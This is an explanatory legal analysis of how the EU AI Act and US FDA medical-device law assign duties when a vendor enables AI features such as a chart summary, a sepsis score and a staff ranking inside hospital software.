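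The chart summary (A) is the hardest to classify. Annex III does not list summarising patient records, so only the product-safety route could make it high-risk. A vendor will describe it as user assistance, since it saves doctors reading time. But a summary that leaves out an allergy can lead to the wrong prescription, and a component is a safety component under Article 6(1b) if its failure would endanger health. That rule matters only if the surrounding product is regulated and needs independent assessment. Software that simply stores and displays records is usually not a medical device, so a summary in ordinary record software would probably not be high-risk, even though its errors could harm patients.

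Two facts could change this. If the vendor advertises the summary as an aid in choosing treatment, the summary may become a medical device in its own right. If the sepsis score has turned the whole record system into a device, the summary is now a component of that device, and a failure of the summary would endanger patients. The summary's status could then depend on how the vendor packaged a different feature. The hospital should ask the vendor which part of the product it has certified as a medical device.

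### When the hospital becomes the provider

An organisation that uses an AI system can take on the provider's duties without meaning to. The European Commission's *Article 25*, the official web version of the amended text, lists three ways this can happen. The organisation may put its own name or trademark on a high-risk system. It may make a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, roughly a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. Or it may change the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The table shows how these rules apply to the hospital.

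| What the hospital does | Likely provider afterwards |
|---|---|
| Uses the staff ranking as the vendor supplied it | The vendor |
| Moves the sepsis alert level within the range in the vendor's instructions | The vendor |
| Renames the sepsis score after itself and offers it to other hospitals | The hospital, though a contract may divide the duties differently |
| Retrains the sepsis score on its own patients | The hospital, unless the vendor planned for this in its assessment |
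| Uses the chart summary to grade nurses' record-keeping for appraisals | The hospital, if the vendor had not offered it for that |

The last case is the most likely to happen by accident, because it needs no technical work. A manager only has to find a new use for a tool the organisation already has. It is not settled whether one manager's improvised use is enough to "modify" a system's purpose, or whether the organisation has to adopt that use as a practice. The Commission says in its draft that it is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank on regulation, described guidelines on both the value chain and substantial modification as still in development in June 2026.

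When a hospital takes over as provider, the vendor stops being the provider of that particular system but still has to help. The Omnibus specifies that the vendor must hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, tell the hospital about known limitations and failure modes, and give it targeted technical access, including for testing and validation. The amendment also added fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for refusing. Without this help, a hospital could not assess a model it did not build.

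The duty does not apply if the first provider "clearly specified" that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. A vendor might therefore try to ship a capable feature, forbid high-risk use in its terms and leave its customers to deal with the consequences. Suppose the hospital's office software includes a general writing assistant, and a personnel manager uses it to rank applicants for a nursing post. Annex III lists the selection of job applicants as a high-risk use. If the vendor's exclusion holds, the hospital has become the provider of a high-risk recruitment system and has no right under Article 25 to any documents about it.

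Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a ban in the vendor's terms would not count if its marketing shows the assistant comparing CVs. The assistant would have been high-risk from the start, and the rule on changing a system's purpose applies only to systems that were not already high-risk. The manager would therefore not have changed its purpose, the vendor would still be the provider, and the exception would not help it. The same reasoning protects the hospital if a vendor sells a column that ranks staff for promotion but adds a disclaimer that nobody may use it for employment decisions.

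A more careful vendor can still satisfy the Commission's draft by excluding recruitment in every manual, advertisement and help page, even if the assistant goes on ranking applicants for anyone who asks. The draft requires the vendor to describe its limits consistently, but not to build them into the software. It interprets the rules on classification, not the exception in Article 25, so the meaning of "clearly specified" in that exception is still open. Read literally, the exception cancels the whole paragraph it belongs to, including the sentence that releases the first provider from its role, although lawmakers presumably meant to remove only the duty to help.

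A vendor can't document a general tool for every use a customer might invent, and a customer that ignores a plain warning has made its own choice. This defence is persuasive when an organisation selected the tool and read the manual, but much less so when the vendor switched the tool on by default for staff who have never seen the manual. The exception treats both cases the same. The Article 25 guidelines could distinguish between them by treating an exclusion as clear only if the vendor put it where users would see it, or backed it with a technical block where one was practical.

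### What the model developer owes the vendor

The vendor cannot explain the chart summary's weaknesses unless the model developer explains the model's. The Act deals with this in two places.

Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare and update documentation for the companies that build on their models. It must describe each model's capabilities and limitations well enough for those companies to meet their own obligations. This duty applies whether or not the finished product is high-risk, with an exception for some freely licensed open-source models. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for model developers, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. Developers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

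Article 25(4) goes further for high-risk systems only, requiring the provider and the supplier of any model, tool or component in the system to make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus made failure to do this punishable by fines as well. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. The AI Office, the Commission department that oversees much of the Act, may publish voluntary template terms for these contracts.

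The gap between the two provisions matters for the chart summary, but not for the sepsis score, because the sepsis vendor built its own model. If the summary is not high-risk, its vendor gets the model's general documentation and whatever else it can negotiate. It has no legal right to access for testing or to a list of the ways the model tends to fail on medical notes. Article 53 doesn't entitle the hospital even to the documentation, because the developer owes that only to companies that build on its model, and the hospital only uses the result.

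Supervision can be split in the same way. Under the European Parliament and Council's amendment, the AI Office alone supervises many AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, also developed the general-purpose model inside them. Regulated products such as medical devices are among the exceptions. Google's Gemini features in Google Workspace seem to fit this rule. The hospital's chart summary does not, because its vendor and its model developer are separate companies. If the summary went wrong, a national authority would deal with the vendor and the Commission with the model developer.

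### When the duties begin

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The original Act would have started them in August 2026 for Annex III systems, such as the staff ranking, and in August 2027 for systems covered by product-safety law, such as the sepsis score. The Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. When the duties start to apply to the sepsis score, a single assessment under medical-device law will also cover the AI Act's requirements.

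The Medical Device Regulation already applies. If the vendor released the sepsis score without the certification the regulation requires, it is in breach now, regardless of when the AI Act's obligations take effect.

The Act will apply to systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus explains that one lawfully supplied unit protects a whole "type and model" of system, so a vendor can keep selling it to new customers as long as the design stays the same. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. A public hospital may well count as a public authority, but a vendor that sells mainly to private clinics could argue that it didn't intend its system for public authorities.

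This rule suits products that don't change after they are sold. But vendors may change online software every week, and CERRE stresses that AI systems in general change frequently. The Act's preamble treats a significant design change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. By definition, a substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee in its first conformity assessment. A system that reached the market before an assessment was required never had one, so there is no baseline against which to compare the new version.

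Vendors therefore have a reason to release a feature before the deadline, even if it is still rough, and then improve it in steps that each look too small to be a significant change. Replacing the language model behind a feature, or retraining a score on data from new patients, ought to count as significant, because either can alter the outputs for every patient. Until the Commission publishes its guidelines on substantial modification, a vendor can argue otherwise, and its customers may not know that the feature has changed.

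The relief applies to the AI system rather than the software around it, so a new AI feature added in 2029 to a record system from 2023 should get none. To check a claim to the relief, a customer needs the date the vendor first supplied that feature and a dated list of changes to its design, and few vendors will volunteer either.

The hospital received the staff ranking before December 2027. If the vendor does not change its design, the AI Act may not require anyone to assess it until August 2030, and if the hospital does not count as a public authority, there is no fixed date. A vendor that skipped medical-device certification could hardly claim the same relief for the sepsis score, because the relief depends on lawful supply.

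## What the using organisation owes under the EU AI Act

The Act also places duties on the deployer, which Article 3 defines as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional purposes. Unlike most deployers, the hospital neither bought nor built the system it uses.

### Can an organisation deploy a feature it never chose?

Whether an organisation counts as a deployer depends on the word "authority". In the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), having authority means "assuming responsibility over the decision to deploy the system" and over how people use it. The Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) repeat this reading and add that a deployer doesn't need technical control, as long as it decides how to use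 the system and for what purposes.

The hospital can argue from this wording that it is not a deployer, because the vendor decided to switch the features on and nobody at the hospital knew about that decision or took responsibility for it. This argument has some support from one of the European Commission's examples, in which a company that commissions an advertisement and lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI is not a deployer.

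But in that example the agency's employees use the AI, whereas the hospital's own nurses act on the sepsis alerts. When employees use a system under their employer's instructions and control, the Commission treats the employer as the deployer. It also reads "use" broadly, so it can include building a system into an organisation's services and processes. The Act's definition does not mention knowledge or consent. If it required either, an organisation could avoid its duties by not reading the software's release notes. If the hospital were not the deployer, nobody would be, since the vendor does not run the ward.

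The hospital's status probably changes over time. If a feature runs in the background and nobody sees its output, the hospital is hardly using it. Once nurses respond to the alerts, the hospital is using the score, and it directs the nurses' work even if no manager has approved the feature. Once someone who can turn the feature off learns of it and leaves it on, the hospital has itself decided to deploy it. The European Commission also wants responsibilities for prohibited practices to reflect who is best placed to prevent harm. Applied here, that principle suggests that responsibility lies with the vendor before the hospital discovers the feature and increasingly with the hospital afterwards.

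No court has settled the point. A hospital that overlooked a line in the update notes has some protection when fines are set, because Article 99 requires authorities to consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent, and lets each member state decide whether and how far to fine public bodies. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council added deployers' duties to the subjects on which the Commission must issue guidelines. Those guidelines could cover cases where a vendor makes the first decision.

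### Duties while a high-risk system is running

Article 26 contains most of a deployer's duties for high-risk systems. The hospital can perform hardly any of them without something from the vendor.

The using organisation must follow the vendor's instructions for the system. The vendor therefore has to supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known limitations and required input. An update note headed "improvements" is not enough. Customers also have few agreed standards for judging what they receive. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one of the official technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it covers vendors' quality management.

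The hospital must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For the sepsis score (B), this means nurses and doctors who know when the score tends to be wrong, are allowed to disregard it, and have time to check the patient. The vendor has to design the score so that staff can interpret, override and stop it. A nurse who sees a red number but not what raised it can do little to oversee the score.

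A deployer that controls the input data must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Suppose the vendor trained the score on data from hospitals that record temperature hourly, but one ward records it twice a day. The ward could be giving the model stale readings while following its own standards. It can find this out only if the vendor discloses how often the model needs new measurements.

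The deployer must also monitor the system based on the vendor's instructions. If it has reason to think that even correct use may endanger people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the authority. To do this, the deployer needs a way to turn the feature off completely and a vendor that responds.

Article 26 does not require the hospital to test the score on its own patients before relying on it, and the vendor does not have to test it there either. The Act therefore does not expressly require anyone to carry out local validation (testing a system on the using organisation's own data and cases). Monitoring may reveal errors that local validation could have caught, but only after nurses have started to act on the scores.

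A hospital that chooses to look for bias may need sensitive data. For example, it would have to know patients' ethnicity to learn whether the score misses more sepsis in one ethnic group. The Omnibus permits deployers to process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases and no other data would do, but it expressly creates no duty to check for bias. Deployers must delete the data afterwards and may not pass them to anyone else. The hospital could therefore tell the vendor that it had found a bias, but could not send the ethnicity data that revealed it.

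Finally, the deployer must keep the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months. With online software, the logs are usually on the vendor's servers. The vendor must also keep the logs it controls, but the hospital needs a way to retrieve them to find out what score a nurse saw on a particular night.

For medical devices, the vendor's duties may be reduced while the deployer's stay in place. The Omnibus lets the Commission limit many of the provider's obligations where device law already gives equivalent protection. That power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, but not the deployer's duties in Article 26.

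### Duties that come before first use

An employer must tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system on them. The hospital would have to tell them about the staff ranking (C) before a ward manager could consult it. The vendor has to explain the feature clearly enough for the hospital to tell its staff what it does.

Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. This duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone using AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It covers only the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, except those that concern critical infrastructure. The deployer describes how and how often it will use the system, who it may affect, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee the system and how people can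 complain. It sends the results to the national authority. To do the assessment properly, the deployer needs the vendor's account of known risks, and it may sometimes rely on an assessment the vendor has already made.

The Omnibus reduced the paperwork by letting a deployer refer to its data-protection impact assessment, or copy parts of it, instead of writing the same analysis twice. The AI Office also has to produce a questionnaire. Reusing the assessment helps only if it covered the AI feature. The hospital's may well date from the original purchase, when the rota software did not yet rank people.

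Public authorities must register their use of most Annex III systems in the EU database. They may not use a system that its provider has not registered.

Lawmakers wrote these duties for an organisation that chooses when to start using a system. When a vendor switches on a high-risk feature overnight, the hospital can be late with all three by the time the first manager logs in. It can fix this only by turning the feature off, completing the steps and turning it on again. If the vendor provides no way to turn the feature off, the hospital may have to stop using that part of the software.

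### What the hospital must tell the people affected

If an Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions about people, the deployer must tell them that it is using the system on them. Article 86 also gives people the right to have the deployer explain the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right covers most Annex III systems. It applies when the deployer bases a decision on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

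A nurse who missed a promotion could ask what part the ranking played. The hospital would not have to publish the model, but "the system placed you ninth" would hardly be a meaningful answer. To say whether sick leave counted against her, the hospital needs to know which factors affected her rank, and it cannot explain the decision properly if the vendor treats those factors as a trade secret.

The sepsis score falls outside these rules because it is high-risk as a medical device, not through Annex III. The hospital therefore need not carry out a fundamental rights assessment for it or register its use. The Act also gives patients no right to learn that the score influenced their treatment, though medical and data-protection law may. In these respects, the Act protects nurses ranked for shifts by software more than patients assessed by the sepsis score.

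The Omnibus postponed the main high-risk duties but not Article 86 or the registration rules. Both have formally applied since 2 August 2026, but they depend on a system being high-risk, and the classification rules for Annex III do not start until December 2027. A nurse's demand for an explanation under Article 86 today would therefore probably fail.

### Duties below the high-risk level

Article 50 has required transparency about certain AI systems since 2 August 2026, whether or not they are high-risk. Two of its four duties fall on providers.

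The first duty is to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system. It does not cover the hospital's current features, because the European Commission excludes decision-support systems that only show users an output and do not let them interact. If the vendor added a question box to the chart summary (A), it would have to tell doctors that an AI was answering, unless this was obvious.

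The Commission considers it obvious that users are dealing with AI when a diagnostic support tool is intended only for properly trained health professionals, or when an internal assistant's users are trained and know they are using AI. A hospital that introduced a tool and taught its staff about it fits these examples, but a doctor who finds a new box on the screen after an unannounced update does not. The vendor's exemption from disclosure can therefore depend on training that only its customer can give. A notice in the terms and conditions would not be enough to replace the disclosure.

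Providers must also put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. The chart summary is generated text, and although the Commission excludes internal systems that only extract and structure data, it does not exclude systems that summarise it. Its narrow exception for internal business tools is unlikely to help, because the output must be strictly technical and not intended for sharing outside the organisation, and doctors may copy a summary into a referral letter. The vendor could argue, under a separate exception in the Act, that a summary does not substantially alter the meaning of the notes, but this is difficult to argue when the feature's main danger is leaving out an allergy.

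The vendor may find it easier to rely on an exemption for short texts. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a law-firm briefing, reports that the Commission has exempted texts of 200 tokens or fewer, roughly 150 English words, so a one-paragraph summary might qualify. The briefing also describes marks in plain text as unreliable for short passages and easy to lose in editing.

Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The mark is meant for software to detect, so it would not help the doctor even if it worked perfectly. Article 50 does not require a visible label on the summary.

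The other two duties fall on deployers. They must tell people when they use AI to recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits, and they must label deepfakes and some published AI-generated text. If the hospital used a writing assistant for a public notice about an outbreak, it would have to disclose this unless someone had reviewed the text and the hospital took editorial responsibility for it.

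The Act bans employers from using AI to infer their employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission applies the ban even if the vendor's terms exclude that use. If an update to the hospital's telephone software started rating switchboard operators' moods from their voices, the hospital would have a strong reason to argue that it had not deployed the feature. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

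The remaining duty, AI literacy under Article 4, applies to deployers of any AI system. The original Act required them to do their best to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. Since the Omnibus, they need only take measures to help staff develop AI literacy, and do not have to guarantee any particular level. The European Parliament and Council cited the burden on smaller organisations as the reason for the change. Article 99 sets no specific fine for breaching this duty, so penalties depend on national law.

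Under the softer wording, deployers are still meant to consider how they use the AI and on whom. For the chart summary, a sensible minimum would be to tell doctors that a language model writes it and can omit things, and that they should check allergies in the record itself. This weak duty is currently the only part of the Act likely to lead deployers to tell them so.

### Who supervises the vendor and the customer

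National market surveillance authorities supervise most providers and deployers, and have been able to enforce the Act's general rules since 2 August 2026. The AI Office instead supervises providers whose AI system is built on a general-purpose model developed by the same company or group, except in sectors such as medical devices and critical infrastructure. It also supervises providers of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, whoever developed the model.

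The AI Office has these powers over a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group, so they do not cover an independent customer such as the hospital. Suppose the hospital's office software contains an assistant that ranks job applicants, and its vendor also developed the model. Once the high-risk rules apply, the AI Office would check whether the vendor had assessed and documented the assistant, and the national authority would check whether the hospital had overseen it and informed the applicants.

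Centralising supervision of the vendor can prevent 27 countries from investigating the same assistant and reaching different conclusions. But a national authority that traces the hospital's failure to a bad default setting can't act against the vendor. It has to send the AI Office a reasoned request with the facts and the suspected breach, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers. Meanwhile, the national authority can act against the hospital, which may have had much less influence over the problem.

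National authorities supervise all three features in the example, because the sepsis score is a medical device, the staff ranking does not use a general-purpose model, and the chart summary and its model come from different companies. If the model's developer bought the vendor, the AI Office would normally take over supervision of the summary's provider, but national authorities would still supervise the hospital.

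### What binds the hospital, and when

The table applies if the hospital is a deployer and the vendor supplies each feature in its present form. It does not cover the hospital's duties under other laws, such as data-protection and employment law.

| Feature | Today | From 2 December 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart summary (A) | AI literacy; the vendor must mark the text unless an exception applies | No change | Article 26 duties, but only if the summary is a medical device or a safety component of one |
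| Sepsis score (B) | AI literacy | No change | Instructions, oversight, input data, monitoring and logs |
| Staff ranking (C) | AI literacy | All the Article 26 duties, plus the rights assessment, registration and explanations | No change |

The last two columns may not apply to the hospital on those dates, because the relief for systems already on the market covers deployers as well as providers. If a staff-ranking feature had been on the market unchanged since 2026, a hospital that first switched it on in 2029 could have no duties under Article 26 until August 2030, the deadline for systems intended for public authorities.

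This relief is a poor reason to postpone the work, because it would end if another overnight update significantly changed the system's design. The hospital could then be using a high-risk system without having informed its staff, assessed the effect on their rights or named anyone to oversee it.

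## When a function inside larger software is a medical device in the United States

Suppose the hospital is in the United States and its vendor installs the same update. Congress has passed no general AI law like the EU's, so whether the vendor had to test each feature before supplying it depends mainly on medical-device law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces that law and judges each function by what it is for, whatever product contains it.

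### One function at a time

Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, an article, including software, is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, among other medical purposes. The FDA's guidance *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) defines a function as a distinct purpose of the product, so software that stores, transfers and analyses data has three functions. The sepsis score (B) can be a device on its own in the United States, whereas in the EU the hospital had to ask whether the score had turned the whole record system into a device.

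Some device software is part of a physical machine, such as the program that controls the flow of an infusion pump. "Software as a medical device" has a medical purpose without being part of such a machine. The sepsis score is an example, since it runs on the hospital's ordinary computers. The FDA's term "device software function" covers both. Under the FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2019), whether a function is a device does not depend on its platform, so a function that is a device on a phone is also a device inside a record system.

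The FDA judges what a function is for by its labelling, its advertising, and oral or written statements by the maker or its representatives, according to Cohen Healthcare Law's *Is Clinical Decision-Making (CDS) Software Expanded or More Legally Ambiguous*. A salesperson's medical claim to a ward manager can therefore count, even if the manual makes no such claim.

The definition of a device does not mention price. However, the rules on notifying the FDA before marketing apply to devices that a company introduces "for commercial distribution", which FDA regulations define as distributing a device "held or offered for sale". A vendor could argue that it never offered a free update for sale, but this argument is weak when the hospital pays for the software that the update belongs to. A university that gives a tool away could make a stronger argument. Neither the multiple-function guidance nor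 the FDA's guidance on decision support makes an exception for free software, so a hospital shouldn't take a zero price as a sign that the vendor needed no clearance.

### The exemption for decision support

In 2016, Congress used the 21st Century Cures Act to remove five kinds of software function from the definition of a medical device. The FDA lists them as administrative support for health facilities; encouragement of a healthy lifestyle; electronic patient records; the transfer, storage and display of data; and limited clinical decision support.

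Clinical decision support gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care. To qualify for the exemption in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a function must meet all four of its conditions. The examples below come from the FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which explains how the agency interprets the exemption.

| Condition | Example that meets it | Example that fails it |
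|---|---|---|
| It does not process medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns from monitoring equipment | Working from a radiologist's written report | Measuring a suspected nodule on the scan itself |
| It displays, analyses or prints medical information | Using a single laboratory glucose result | Using the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
| It supports a health professional's decision without directing it | A prioritised list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat | An insulin-dose calculator for patients to use themselves |
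| It lets the professional check the basis of the recommendation | Treatment options for kidney failure, shown with the guideline and how the patient matches it | Follow-up options after a mammogram, with no account of which variables mattered |

The FDA recognises a continuum between a single measurement and a pattern, and its examples set the threshold for a pattern quite low. Hourly pulse and oxygen readings from a patient's record count as a pattern when software uses them to warn of deterioration. However, software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several intravenous fluids can remain exempt.

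The mammogram tool in the table shows how much a vendor has to disclose. In the FDA's example, the vendor trained the tool on 100,000 cases from ten sites and disclosed the tool's purpose, intended users and overall performance. Doctors had enough time to consider the recommendations. The FDA would still treat the tool as a device because the vendor did not adequately disclose the inputs, the make-up of the development and test data, or the main variables behind each recommendation.

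A vendor can therefore keep some tools outside device law by explaining them well. This is reasonable if doctors read the explanation, but for a bundled feature it may be on a help page that nobody at the hospital has opened. The exemption depends on what the vendor enables doctors to check, not on whether they check it. The FDA recognises automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, which increases when people have to act quickly. It does not accept that a professional can independently review recommendations for a critical, time-sensitive decision, so software for such decisions fails the fourth condition however well the vendor documents it.

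### The January 2026 revision

The FDA published an earlier final version of this guidance in 2022. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics argued that the 2022 version imposed conditions with no basis in the statute. The FDA replaced it on 6 January 2026 without seeking public comment, then reissued the new version on 29 January with a minor correction.

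*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares the 2022 and January 2026 versions. In 2022 the FDA wrote that software was a device if it gave a risk score for a specific disease, or a single answer instead of a list of options. The 2026 version omits both statements. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the function meets every other condition, the FDA now intends to use "enforcement discretion", which means the function is still legally a device but the agency does not plan to enforce the device requirements against its maker.

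Gonzalez and Newberger wonder why the FDA did not widen its reading of the exemption. They note that using discretion instead lets the agency withdraw it later. A hospital may therefore be using software that is legally a device, that nobody at the FDA has reviewed, and whose regulatory treatment could change without a new law.

The examples suggest that the time available to act matters a great deal. The FDA would not enforce its rules against software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would if the same software predicted an event in the next 24 hours. It also leaves alone estimates of the risk of death within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant, but intends to oversee software that uses near-real-time measurements to predict death in hospital and guide urgent care. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that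 the FDA has not said what time frame would qualify for enforcement discretion. A vendor whose score predicts deterioration over the next week would have to guess whether it qualifies.

The FDA also relaxed its expectations on disclosure. A vendor may now summarise its method in detail suited to the user and put the information most relevant to the decision first. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome this for companies with complex or proprietary algorithms, but they question whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety, since risk scores that haven't been properly validated can endanger patients. Their doubt carries some weight because they are lawyers who advise companies on the guidance.

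On 7 January, the day after the revision, the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software as a medical device, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). The January decision-support guidance is still current, but the American Hospital Association (2026) asked the FDA in August to clarify it further.

### Functions the FDA reviews and functions it doesn't

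The Cures Act bars the FDA from regulating a non-device software function as a device merely because it is in the same product as a device function. When the FDA reviews the device function, however, it may consider how the non-device function affects that function. The agency applies the same approach to devices that are exempt from review before sale and to those under enforcement discretion.

The maker has to assess whether the other function affects the safety or effectiveness of the device function and, if so, whether the effect could be harmful. For example, the other function might supply data for a calculation, take up part of the same screen or slow the processor. If the effect could be harmful, the maker describes it in its submission to the FDA and shows how it has dealt with the risk. If not, the maker can usually leave the other function out of the submission but must keep the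 assessment for inspectors.

One of the FDA's examples is a product that diagnoses traumatic brain injury from brain-wave recordings and an electronic questionnaire. The FDA would look at how wrong answers might affect the diagnosis, but it would not evaluate the questionnaire itself.

If the hospital's sepsis score took some of its data from the chart summary (A), the FDA could ask how an error in the summary would affect the score. If the two only shared a screen, it could ask whether the summary might hide or delay an alert. In either case, if the summary is not a device, the FDA would consider only its effect on the score, and would not ask whether a doctor who relied on the summary might prescribe the wrong drug.

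The FDA accepts that "an approved or cleared device may include functionality that FDA has not assessed", and intends to say so in the public summary of its decision. A hospital therefore learns very little from a vendor's statement that its record system is "FDA-cleared". The hospital needs to look up the decision and check which function it covers, and for which patients and uses.

The same approach applies to updates. A vendor that changes a function outside the review must assess whether the change could significantly affect the device function, and may need a new submission if it could. The vendor could therefore replace the language model behind a non-device summary without making a new submission to the FDA, provided the sepsis score still worked as before.

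### Can a vendor keep a risky function out of review?

Whether a software function is a medical device depends on its purpose and on the terms of the exemptions. A function can often be lawfully exempt even if its errors could be fatal. For example, the FDA lists drug-allergy warnings among the functions that can be exempt, although a missed warning could kill a patient.

A vendor cannot take a function out of review just by calling it administrative, because the FDA also considers what the vendor tells customers. But the vendor can redesign the function, for example to offer several options instead of raising an alarm, show its sources, or stop reading data from bedside monitors. Some of these changes would make the function safer, which is a good argument for the exemption, but others might only make it less useful. The FDA recommends separating a device function's code and data from the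 rest of the product. This protects the device function from faults and cyberattacks elsewhere, makes it easier to review, and helps the vendor show that the rest of the product does not need the FDA's attention.

The FDA had little choice about where to limit its oversight of non-device software because, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Multifunctional Devices* (2020) explains, the guidance implements the Cures Act's ban on regulating such functions directly. The FDA chose to treat other combinations the same way, including those with hardware, because it believes the same principles should apply to all products with several functions. It also wants to limit submissions to the information it needs to assess the device function.

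The evidence that it is safe to exempt non-device software functions is fairly thin. Hall Render's *FDA Requests Input on Non-Device Software Functions and Patient Safety* (2026) reports that the FDA's December 2024 review generally found more benefits than risks in these functions, but that the FDA acknowledged harms may be underrepresented because nobody has to report them. The exemption therefore removes some of the evidence needed to judge whether it is safe. The FDA took comments until 13 August 2026 for its next review.

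Under the statute, decision support is not exempt if it meets the legal criteria for the highest-risk class of device. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can also bring an exempt function back under device law by finding, after notice and a comment period, that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. Such a finding needs evidence, which is harder to obtain without mandatory reports.

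### Review before supply, and plans for later changes

The FDA puts devices into three classes by risk. Many low-risk devices need no review before sale, but their makers must still meet general requirements such as registration and good manufacturing practice. For other devices, a software maker will normally use one of these routes:

- In a 510(k) notification, it shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market. The FDA then "clears" the device.
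- In a De Novo request, it asks the FDA to classify a new type of low- or moderate-risk device that has no suitable equivalent.
- In a premarket approval application, it submits evidence that a high-risk device is safe and effective.

The vendor of a sepsis score would probably use the 510(k) route if it could find a suitable device for comparison, and the De Novo route if it could not. In either case, the FDA would review the vendor's evidence, which need not include data from any patients at the hospital in the example.

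After the FDA clears a device, its maker may need a new submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for makers who want to retrain an AI model regularly. A predetermined change control plan is meant to solve this problem. In it, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, what results it will require and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new submission.

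Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first such plans to 2020, several years before Congress expressly authorised them. For the sepsis score, a plan might allow the vendor to retrain it on new patient records each year, provided the new version still detected a stated share of cases on a fixed test set. The plan could not allow the vendor to add an unrelated medical purpose, so it would not have covered adding the score to a record system that had never had one.

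A plan gives the FDA some control over future updates, but it does not ensure that anyone tests them at the hospital. A version that performs better on the vendor's test set could still perform worse on one ward. The FDA's wider guidance on managing AI devices after their release has been a draft since January 2025. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency has made finishing it a top priority for fiscal year 2027.

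### What the maker and the hospital each owe

US device law puts nearly all the duties on the maker. The table compares the maker's duties with those of a hospital, which is a "user facility" under the reporting rules.

| Situation | Maker of the device function | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Obtain any clearance or approval required; test the function; provide adequate instructions | No duty to test it |
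| Update | Assess the change; follow an authorised plan or make a new submission if necessary | No duty to test the new version |
| Death the device may have contributed to | Investigate and report to the FDA | Report to the FDA and the maker within ten working days |
| Serious injury the device may have contributed to | Investigate and report to the FDA | Report to the maker within ten working days, or to the FDA if the maker is unknown |
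| Malfunction without injury | Report if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury | May report voluntarily |

A hospital that has reported a death or serious injury must also send the FDA a yearly summary. The U.S. Code's *Sec. 360i* defines a serious injury as one that is life-threatening, causes permanent impairment or damage, or needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent such impairment or damage.

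Unlike the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, these duties do not require the hospital to assign human oversight or keep the software's logs. The hospital may get some information about the feature through separate federal rules on patient-record software, but those rules don't provide for testing the score on its behalf.

Even the reporting duty is hard to meet when nobody has listed the feature. If the sepsis score stays low while a patient deteriorates and dies, the death looks like an ordinary death from sepsis. The nurse received no alert and has no reason to suspect the software. To report the death, someone at the hospital would have to know that the score existed, find out what it showed before the patient died, and realise that it was a device.

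If the chart summary is not a device, the hospital does not have to tell the FDA about a death caused by an allergy missing from the summary. The answer is less clear if the summary might have affected the sepsis score. The maker of a product with several functions must report an event to the FDA even if it isn't sure which function was at fault, provided the information reasonably suggests that the device may have contributed. The maker can report the event only after learning about it, usually from the hospital.

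### Assistants sold without a medical claim

A doctor may paste a patient's notes into a general chatbot, or ask the assistant in the hospital's office software to summarise a referral letter. If the tool's maker presents it only as a general writing aid, it is normally not a medical device, because the maker does not intend it for a medical purpose. The doctor's use does not by itself change that intention.

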